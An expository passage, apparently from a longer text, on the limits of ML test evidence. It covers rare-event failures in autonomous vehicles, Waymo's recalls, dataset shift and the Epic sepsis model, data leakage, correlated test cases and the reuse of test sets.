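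Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slides. In his blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, he argues that if the tail is heavy, it could prevent developers from reaching acceptable safety by driving, failing and fixing. Vehicles would then also need a way to detect unfamiliar situations. In the later essay, he argues that the industry has in effect conceded the point by employing remote assistants, people who advise a car when its software is unsure. Remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help, and learned components tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations.

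### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), argue that most data contain very little information about dangerous events, because such events are rare and driving involves a vast number of variables. They call this the curse of rarity and consider it the essential problem, rather than the shape of the distribution's tail.

It affects training because a network learns from the gradient, a calculation of how each parameter should change to improve the results. Developers estimate the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. If the ordinary examples cancel out on average, they add noise to the estimate without adding any information. Under that condition, Liu and Feng prove that

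$$\sigma^2_{\text{all}} \;\ge\; 10^{\,r}\,\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}, \qquad r = -\log_{10} P(\text{dangerous event}).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is the variance of the estimate from the whole batch, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}$ is the variance when the calculation ignores the ordinary examples. For events with a probability of one in a million, $r$ is 6 and $\sigma^2_{\text{all}}$ is at least a million times $\sigma^2_{\text{rare}}$. Liu and Feng describe this as exponential growth, but $r$ is a logarithm, so the factor is one divided by the event's probability.

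The proof also assumes that the typical size of an example's gradient does not depend on whether the example is dangerous, which Liu and Feng expect to be roughly true mainly at the beginning of training. A possible remedy is to ignore the ordinary examples, but this requires somebody to identify the dangerous ones. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and Feng (2022) warn that car crashes alone may not be enough, because the model also has to learn from near misses.

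Existing methods for unbalanced data usually work for ratios of up to about 1,000 to one, but the ratio of ordinary to dangerous driving data often exceeds a million to one. The imbalance grows as cars become safer, because safer cars produce fewer dangerous events to learn from. Testers face the same shortage, which is one reason they search for dangerous cases in simulation.

Liu and Feng are right about measurement, because both of Koopman's cars have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles and the test therefore measures their initial failure rates equally well. But the shape of the tail matters a great deal once developers start fixing the problems they find.

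### Estimating what the sample has not seen

A sample contains some evidence about what it lacks. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, uses the number of kinds that occurred exactly once:

$$\hat{M} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

Here $N_1$ is the number of kinds with a single example in the sample, $n$ is the sample size, and $\hat{M}$ is the estimated share of future cases whose kind is not in the sample. If the operator sorts the 20,000 test encounters into kinds and finds 60 with a single example, the estimate is 60/20,000, or 0.3%.

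We can see why this works by removing one encounter from the sample at random. Its kind is absent from the other 19,999 exactly when it was the only example. This is true of 60 encounters, so the chance is 60 in 20,000. The next encounter on the road should have nearly the same chance of being a new kind.

For the fleet, 0.3% is about 3,000 encounters a year of kinds that nobody tested. The detector may handle most of them correctly, because encounters missing from the test set aren't necessarily difficult. But the operator tolerates only one miss in ten years, so the detector could miss no more than one in 30,000 of these encounters, even if it never missed anybody else.

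The estimate assumes that the encounters are independent random draws from unchanging conditions of use. If the operator deliberately added unusual cases to the test set, or filmed one street festival for an hour, the count of single examples would no longer support the estimate. The estimate is also imprecise. With 60 single examples, the margin of error is at least a quarter of the estimate in either direction. With no single examples, the estimate is zero, but a kind of encounter that makes up one in 6,700 could still be missing from the test set by chance.

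The estimate's biggest weakness is that it depends on how the operator divides images into kinds. It is zero if the operator distinguishes only day from night, because no kind then occurs just once, and 100% if every image counts as its own kind. The operator has to fix the kinds before counting, and they should separate situations that the detector might handle differently, but nobody knows for certain which situations those are.

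Developers can apply the same method to failures alone. With Koopman's 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, so an estimated 99% of future surprises would be of a new kind. With 100 kinds, hardly any surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the estimate would be close to zero. Developers can therefore expect fixes to help if the same few failures keep recurring, but not to help much if each failure is different.

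### Subgroups hidden in an average

Even when a test set includes a rare group, people can overlook how badly the model does on it. Suppose 100 of the 20,000 encounters involve wheelchair users and the detector misses ten of them, while missing only ten of the other 19,900 people. The overall miss rate is still 0.1%, but the detector misses wheelchair users about 200 times as often as everyone else. If a retrained version missed 15 wheelchair users and three other people, its overall score would improve.

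A label such as "pedestrian" covers several subgroups, and a test score that averages over them can hide poor performance on one of them. Researchers call this hidden stratification. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2020, studied a model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Many of the patients had already been treated with a chest drain. The model did much better on these patients than on untreated ones, who most needed the diagnosis.

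Koopman's team found a similar problem in an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its developers had apparently not trained it in rain or near roadworks, so it tended to miss people such as construction workers. His 2018 slides also show detectors missing a person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle, backgrounds that few developers would think to label in their data.

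The direct remedy is to report a miss rate for each subgroup. As with strata, someone has to think of the subgroups first, so developers also look through the misses for shared features. Results for small subgroups are also imprecise. Ten misses among 100 wheelchair users are compatible with a true miss rate between about 5% and 18%.

### Coverage measures for neural networks

Software testers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during at least one test. In 2017 Pei and colleagues proposed an equivalent for neural networks. A neuron is one of the network's simple computing units, and neuron coverage is

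$$\frac{\text{neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test}}{\text{all neurons}}.$$

If a tenth of the neurons never became active, the tests left part of the network's behaviour unexercised, and more varied images might activate those neurons. High neuron coverage is much less informative than low coverage. A shop awning may activate the same neuron as an umbrella, so the neuron counts as covered even if no test includes a pedestrian under an umbrella. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the answers were right, so a detector could miss every pedestrian in the test and still have full coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that increasing neuron coverage led to test sets that found fewer defects and contained images that were less natural.

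Input coverage, the share of listed conditions or combinations that the tests include, is easier to interpret, because an empty cell such as "child, night, rain" shows the operator what to film next. But after one success in a cell, the failure rate there could still be as high as 95%, at 95% confidence. The list may also omit the condition that matters. Ordinary junctions cover every pairing of a person, a pole and a stop sign, but the road worker's sign would remain untested unless somebody had listed whether the pole is fixed. Neither measure can support a claimed failure rate.

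### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's driverless taxis have a far lower crash rate than human drivers, but the company has repeatedly recalled them over faults that occur in particular situations. Its filings with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe several of these faults in detail.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, so it sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the school bus and moved it on.

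The December recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions, and it had finished installing a fix on 17 November. A year later NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, though opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) adds that the total number of incidents is confidential, and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

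At least one later incident seems to have had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus in January. The car sent a remote assistant a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Koopman suspects some faults persist because retraining large learned systems is an unreliable way to remove bad behaviour. That may explain other school bus incidents, but retraining the software would not have corrected the assistant's answer.

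Driving errors at freeway roadworks led to further recalls. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the fault to software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo decided on the recall in June and had updated all 3,871 vehicles by the end of the month.

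Similar incidents happened again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) says the last three came only days after an update meant to keep cars away from closed lanes. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. The recall it filed on 19 November apparently covers the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, including a newer generation of the driving system that the June recall did not cover. Some of the autumn incidents may therefore not be failures of the June fix.

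Waymo filed another recall the same day, for intersections where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that this recall came after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for these intersections on 6 November but was still working on a fix for the closed lanes.

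School buses, traffic cones and police officers are all familiar objects, and in several of these cases the software had recognised what was there. The cars had already stopped for the school buses, for example. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a car on a faster road might detect a flooded lane and slow down without stopping. Better object recognition would not have prevented these failures, because the fault lay in how the car responded. The failures also came in clusters rather than independently, as one would expect when thousands of cars run the same software.

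Such faults barely change crash statistics. If all 12 of the cited school bus incidents had injured a child, Waymo's rate of injury crashes up to June 2026 would have risen from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles, or from 82% to about 81% below the human benchmark.

The recalls are consistent with the low crash rate, since Waymo reported no collisions from either the school bus fault or the autumn freeway incidents. They do not show how often the cars fail in these situations, because the filings omit the number of school buses and closed lanes the cars handled correctly. It is also unclear whether human drivers do better, as five other vehicles passed the same school bus in Austin, four of them before the Waymo car did.

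## Changes in the data after testing: covariate, label and concept shift

Developers collect test data before they deploy the model, so even a large, representative test set with plenty of rare cases describes past conditions. Inferring safety from a test score therefore also assumes that conditions will stay stable. They can change in several ways, and a correction for one kind of change can give a badly wrong answer when applied to another.

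### Two ways to factor the same distribution

As before, $X$ is an input and $Y$ is its right answer. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two equivalent ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(Y \mid X)\,P(X) = P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)$$

$P(X)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(Y \mid X)$ is how likely each answer is for a given input. $P(Y)$ is how often each answer occurs, and $P(X \mid Y)$ describes the inputs that go with a given answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) defines the main kinds of shift by which of these factors change:

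- Covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes but $P(Y \mid X)$ does not. In winter more people wear thick coats and hoods, but a person in a hood is still a pedestrian.
- Label shift: $P(Y)$ changes but $P(X \mid Y)$ does not. During an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray.
- Concept shift: $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ both change. Suppose a city passes a law that vehicles must stop for people waiting at a crossing as well as for people on it. The camera images are the same as before, but for some of them the right answer is now "stop".

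Label shift usually changes $P(Y \mid X)$ too. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence in an epidemic, even though the disease still causes the same cough. Label shift is a natural assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, while covariate shift is more natural when the input causes the label.

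A real change often fits more than one of these definitions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% in the third week before the first COVID-19 case to 21% in the third week after it. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of their healthier patients (covariate shift). Severe illness was probably more common among those who remained (label shift). Hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so the right response to the same readings may have changed (concept shift). The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The researchers did not measure whether the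 alerts had become less accurate.

### An alarm at two prevalences

Suppose an alarm for some disease has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it detects 90% of ill patients, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it stays silent for 95% of healthy ones. Prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. With sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and prevalence $\pi$, the share of alarms that are correct is

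$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)}.$$

Pure label shift changes $\pi$ but leaves $s$ and $c$ alone. For 10,000 patients, the results are:

| | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients detected | 900 | 90 |
| Ill patients missed | 100 | 10 |
| False alarms | 450 | 495 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 67% | 15% |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 94.95% |

Accuracy rises slightly because the alarm does better on healthy patients, and there are now more of them. A developer who monitored only accuracy would see just this improvement, while nurses would find that more than five alarms in six were false and might start to ignore them. If prevalence rose to 20% instead and sensitivity stayed the same, the alarm would miss 200 patients in 10,000, twice as many as at 10%.

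In the pedestrian detector's test, a fifth of the stretches of road had a pedestrian on them, and 98% of the detections were correct. If the buses moved to a rural route with a pedestrian on one stretch in 1,000, the detector would still miss only 0.1% of pedestrians, but five in six of its detections would be false alarms.

### How to correct for each kind

Let $p$ stand for probabilities in the test data and $q$ for probabilities in current use. Under covariate shift, engineers can give each test case an importance weight, the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in the test:

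$$w(x) = \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}, \qquad \hat{R}_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

This is the earlier reweighting by stratum, with every possible input treated as its own stratum. It works because $p(x)$ cancels out in the average, leaving the errors weighted by $q(x)$.

This weighting fails if some inputs in use never occurred in testing, because $p(x)$ is then zero and there is no test result to weight. Having very few such test cases is almost as bad. If 20 of the 20,000 test encounters took place in snow, and snow accounts for 20% of encounters this winter, each of those 20 gets a weight of 200, so a single miss among them adds one percentage point to the estimated miss rate. For images, engineers also have to estimate $q(x)/p(x)$ over thousands of pixels, and Lipton and colleagues note that the usual methods do this poorly.

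Under label shift the weights are simpler, $w(y) = q(y)/p(y)$, but nobody knows $q(y)$ without labels. Lipton and colleagues estimate it from the model's own outputs. In the two-answer case, the alarm rate $a$ in current use must equal $s\pi + (1-c)(1-\pi)$, which gives

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{a - (1-c)}{s - (1-c)}.$$

If the alarm now sounds for 5.85% of patients, the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.05)/0.85, or 1%. When the model can give more than two answers, the same calculation uses the confusion matrix $C$, which shows how often the model gives each answer for each correct answer. If $\mu$ lists how often the model gives each answer in current use, the estimated weights are $\hat{w} = C^{-1}\mu$. Epidemiologists had used a version of this method by 1966.

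The method requires $C$ to be invertible, so it fails for an alarm that sounds equally often for ill and healthy patients. It also fails if a disease appears that was absent from the test data. Most importantly, it fails if $P(X \mid Y)$ changes. Suppose prevalence is still 1%, but a new laboratory machine has reduced specificity to 90%. The alarm then sounds for 10.8% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 6.8%.

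After concept shift, the old labels are wrong for some inputs, and no weighting can correct them. Engineers have to draw new cases at random from current use, get people to label them under the new rules, and measure the error rate again. This also works after covariate or label shift. It fails if the labels arrive too late, if there are too few to support the claimed rate, or if people label only the cases where the model raised an alarm, because that leaves out the cases it missed.

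### Monitoring without labels

Labels are expensive, so operators would like to detect shift from the inputs alone. This cannot work for concept shift in general. If $q(x) = p(x)$ for every input, then every statistic of the inputs or the model's outputs has the same distribution as before, because the outputs depend only on the inputs. Suppose 2% of images show somebody waiting at a crossing. A component that was always right before the new law is now wrong in 2% of images, but its monitoring data look the same as before.

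*Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) points out that, in the setting it studies, unlabelled data also cannot settle whether covariate or label shift has occurred. *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) reports that the two assumptions tend to give conspicuously different estimates. Suppose a hospital tested the alarm at 10% prevalence, now records only whether it sounds, and sees the alarm rate fall from 13.5% to 5.85%. Under label shift, the new prevalence is 1%. Under covariate shift, the proportion who are ill stays at 67% among patients with an alarm and 1.2% among the others, so the new prevalence is 5%. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a broader assumption that includes both kinds of shift.

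Monitoring without labels can catch some harmful changes. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to test a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor compared the model's outputs on old and new patients. It detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two kinds of test, but no shift when two hospitals upgraded a third test. It detected a shift in April 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, but none for the pandemic as a whole.

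The researchers then used the known outcomes to measure changes in the model's AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the outcome than to one without it (guessing gives 0.5). After one of the changes in testing, the AUC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. The monitor alone could not have shown this drop. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems that it is impossible in general to predict how much a model will degrade.

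### Rebuilt test sets and new hospitals

A model's score can change even when a test is repeated very carefully. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using the same image sources and labelling instructions as the originals. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which nearly tripled its error rate from 1.6% to 4.5%.

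With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance could explain a difference in accuracy of only about one percentage point. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy mainly to slightly harder images, because keeping only the easiest candidates restored almost exactly the original accuracies. An operator checking the old and new images against a list of conditions would probably have found no difference between them.

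*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten data sets with changes of the kind that occur in practice. A model for detecting tumours in tissue samples was 93.2% accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data and 70.3% accurate at a new one. The new data in such a comparison may simply be harder, so where possible the researchers also trained a model partly on data from the new conditions. For counting heads of wheat in photographs, a model trained this way scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for one trained only on the original fields, so the change itself lowered the score by about 14 percentage points.

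These results do not show how often shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues chose data sets with large drops. They left out several real shifts without an appreciable drop, including object recognition for driving in different locations, which is the closest case to the buses. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports a less selective review of 86 radiology algorithms, which found that 81% were less accurate on data from elsewhere and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.1 in AUC.

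### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, made the sepsis model behind the pandemic alerts. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's fact sheet listed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model, which hundreds of hospitals adopted.

In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which covered 38,455 hospitalisations in 2018 and 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 hospitalisations with sepsis (67%) despite raising alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, only about 12% of which involved sepsis.

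Part of the gap comes from a disagreement about how to define sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers as saying that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes and was not clinically meaningful. A hospital that used the model to find clinical sepsis was therefore using it to predict a different outcome from the one Epic had tested.

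External studies have reported AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the same sepsis model, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. A change in prevalence alone cannot explain this range, because the AUC does not depend on the proportion of patients who have sepsis. The patients, the hospitals' records or the definitions must also have differed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model performed worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

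Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had made this adjustment. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, in line with or better than Epic's figures of 0.83 to 0.86, while the old version's ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

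A threshold chosen at one hospital would not have suited another. The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would have missed many more patients. Prevalence also affected the share of alerts that were correct. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC (0.92), but only 20% of its alerts were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, where the AUC was 0.85 and sepsis was more than three times as common. The researchers recommend that each hospital validate the model locally.

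### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same test score can respond differently to the same shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. The copies' accuracies on ImageNet had a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points and the average accuracy was 20%. Accuracy on the ordinary images was little help in predicting which copies would do best on the pixelated ones.

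They also trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave equally trustworthy confidence scores on images from familiar cameras, but the trustworthiness of their scores differed markedly on images from the new type.

The choice of seed does not always have a large effect. On photographs of objects in unusual settings, the 50 classifiers averaged 26% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so the low average mattered far more than the differences between seeds. Still, the bus operator should run any test under changed conditions on the exact detector it will deploy, because a retrained copy with the same score may behave differently.

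### Current models

Modern models trained on both images and text perform better on unfamiliar images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), they took 14 of the top 15 places for accuracy on shifted data. The best of them reached 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best model trained on a large collection of unlabelled images.

Large drops in accuracy still occur. *OODBench* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 93% of questions correctly on familiar images, 58% on shifted ones and 42% on a harder set. The last figure is worse than guessing, which suggests that the harder set is difficult largely because of how its images were selected. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on images with 19 kinds of damage and found that mild damage could raise accuracy while making the models' confidence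 less reliable, so measuring accuracy alone can miss this problem.

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open language models on 12 data sets of dated items, some going back more than a decade. The older the test items, the less accurately scores on them predicted performance on later items. Using only the latest year's score, instead of the average over all years, reduced the prediction error by about a third. On a coding benchmark, the error more than doubled as the age of the evaluation rose from one month to twelve.

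Thomas and colleagues found that the accuracy of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 declined over the years on a task about scientific citations but rose on questions about the news. An old score can therefore underestimate current accuracy as well as overestimate it.

Users change too. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) trained small language models on real requests from one period, place or group of users and tested them on requests from another. Across 192 such settings, these models lost an average of 73% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, against models trained on requests from the new setting. Training on requests from the new setting therefore helped, but the 73% is a share of comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy, and it doesn't measure how much worse the answers were.

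### The linear relation, and where it breaks

One argument for test sets is that models that score better before a shift usually score better after it. In Recht and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each percentage point gained on the old ImageNet test corresponded to a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested this with more than 3,000 trained models. They plotted each model's accuracy before and after a shift, on a scale that stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. The points often lay close to a straight line. The $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. Changing the type of model, the amount of training data or the length of training usually moved a model along the line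 rather than off it. This gives a developer choosing between two detectors before winter a good reason to pick the one with the higher test score.

The relation is weak or absent in some important cases. Models that identified tumours with 95% accuracy in tissue from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, to 95% in tissue from a new hospital. The linear relation was also much weaker for animal photographs from new cameras ($R^2$ of 0.54) when models had no earlier training on other images, and it did not hold for some artificial changes, such as adding random noise.

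Even with a perfect line, engineers cannot predict accuracy after a shift unless they know the line's slope and position, which differ from one shift to another. To find them, engineers have to test several models on labelled data from the new conditions, but they could use the same data to test the detector directly.

### Stating the stability premise

"Conditions stay stable" is too vague to check, and strictly it is always false. A safety argument should instead state which changes it allows, for how long, and how the operator will find out if the limits no longer hold. For the buses, the premise might read:

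> The detector misses fewer than 0.5% of pedestrians on routes 1 to 12 until 30 June, with the current cameras and software. Between 20% and 40% of encounters happen at night, and none happen in snow. The rules on who counts as a pedestrian do not change.

The operator can check the conditions on night and snow from the buses' own records, without labels. A named person has to watch for changes in the rules, because they cannot be detected from the camera images. To monitor the miss rate itself, staff could label 3,000 randomly chosen encounters a month and withdraw the detector if it missed nine or more. At the tested rate of 0.1%, it would miss three on average, and about 0.4% of months would produce a false alarm. The check would have a 96% chance of catching a rise to 0.5% within a month, but only a 15% chance of catching a rise to 0.2%, or about 63% over six months. Staff could not use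 a check of this size to confirm that the detector still met a target of one miss in ten million.

The premise also requires a rule for what to do after the monitor detects a shift. In the Toronto study, updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift significantly improved its performance during the pandemic. But the old test results do not directly apply to an updated model, so the operator has to decide in advance which tests an updated detector must pass before it goes back on the road.

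## Independence of the test data

Reusing the same 20,000 encounters is the cheapest way to test each updated detector, but the developer learns a little about them from every result, so later versions may do well on them without being any better on the road. Independence can also fail earlier, if information from the test data gets into training, or if the test encounters are so alike that they provide much less information than the same number of independent encounters would.

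### Leakage from test to training

Leakage means that information from the test data, or information unavailable in use, reaches the model during training or selection. For the bus detector it could happen in several ways:

| Leak | Example | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Someone saved a clip twice, and one copy went into each set | Remove duplicates, then keep each drive's images together |
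| Shared people or places | Both sets contain the same street with the same parked cars | Split by group or place, so each street is in only one set |
| Later data in training | The detector trains on Tuesday's roadworks and faces Monday's in the test | Split by time, with the test data last |
| Shared preprocessing | Engineers use all the images, including the test images, to decide which image features to keep | Split first, then fit every step on the training data alone |
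| Information unavailable in use | The recordings include the brake signal of a human driver who had seen the pedestrian | Allow only inputs that will exist at the moment of prediction |

Splitting images at random does not make the test set independent of the training set when several images come from the same patient. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University built a pneumonia detector from 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients and at first split the images at random. Many patients therefore had X-rays in both the training and test sets, and the network may have scored well partly by recognising those patients.

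The right way to split the data into training and test sets depends on the claim the test is meant to support. If the buses will only ever use the streets in the training data, familiarity with those streets is a legitimate advantage, and the operator should test on later drives along them. If the fleet is going to expand to new streets, the operator needs to test on streets that are not in the training data.

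Leakage has misled researchers in many sciences. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that had found errors in 329 papers. By May 2024, the running list on their Princeton University website of the same name covered 648 papers in 30 fields. In law, one review found faults in 156 of 171 papers. The list includes only fields where a review found errors, so it cannot show how common leakage is overall. It also counts unrepresentative test sets as leakage.

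Kapoor and Narayanan studied civil war prediction most closely. Several papers had reported that complex models far outperformed logistic regression, a much older statistical method. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together, and in another, some inputs were proxies for the outcome. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantively better. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

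### Test cases that depend on one another

Test data can be entirely separate from the training data and still contain many near-repetitions. Survey statisticians allow for this with the design effect, which converts $n$ grouped cases into an equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

Here $m$ is the number of cases in each group and $r$ is the correlation between the results of two cases in the same group. Suppose the 20,000 encounters come from 200 drives of 100 encounters each, with a within-drive correlation of 0.2. The effective sample size is then 20,000/20.8, or about 960.

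With that correlation, a detector that has missed one person on a drive has about a 20% chance of missing any other person on the same drive, perhaps because of fog or a dirty lens. All 20 misses could easily come from a single bad drive. The test result is therefore equivalent to roughly one miss in 960 independent encounters, which raises the upper 95% confidence limit on the miss rate from 0.145% to about 0.5%.

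Longer drives would hardly increase the effective sample, which would still be just under 1,000 with 1,000 encounters on each of the 200 drives. Spreading the original 20,000 encounters over 2,000 drives would raise it to about 7,100. With so few misses, any estimate of $r$ is imprecise, which is another reason to record many separate drives.

### Choosing a model by its test score

Suppose a developer trains 1,000 detectors that all have a true miss rate of 0.2% and make their mistakes independently. On average they miss 40 of the 20,000 test pedestrians, but the one that scores best by chance will probably miss only about 21. If the developer picks that one and reports its score, they will claim a miss rate of about 0.1%, half the true rate.

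A standard bound shows how much allowance to make. For one model and $n$ independent cases, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured error $\hat{R}$ differs from the true error $R$ by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$P\big(|\hat{R}-R| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With $k$ candidates, the probability that at least one estimate is this far off is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, $2k\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting the sum to 5% and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

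$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(40k)}{2n}}.$$

For 20,000 independent encounters, the margin is about 1.0 percentage point with one candidate and 1.6 points with 1,000. It grows slowly with the number of candidates, $k$, because $k$ is inside a logarithm.

The bound is very loose for rare errors because it must also hold for a model that is wrong half the time. A margin of one percentage point is ten times the detector's miss rate. An exact binomial calculation is more useful here. If each of 1,000 candidates gets its own upper limit at 99.995% confidence, all the limits hold together with at least 95% confidence, and the limit for 20 misses rises from 0.145% to about 0.22%.

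Both calculations require the developer to fix the candidates before seeing any test results. In practice, developers look at the scores before designing the next model. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, note that the error can then grow to the order of $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 22 percentage points for 1,000 models and 20,000 cases. A developer could produce such an error by submitting many random guesses, keeping those that score above average, and combining them by majority vote. The combination would score well on the test set but no better than chance on other data.

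A developer who runs a public benchmark only once can also benefit from earlier use of it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out that each published model contains some information about the test set, which later models inherit.

### Evidence on repeated use

Repeated use of test sets has done less damage than this theory allows. Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and found no sign of diminishing returns after years of competition on the old ones, although they could not rule out every form of overfitting to the test set.

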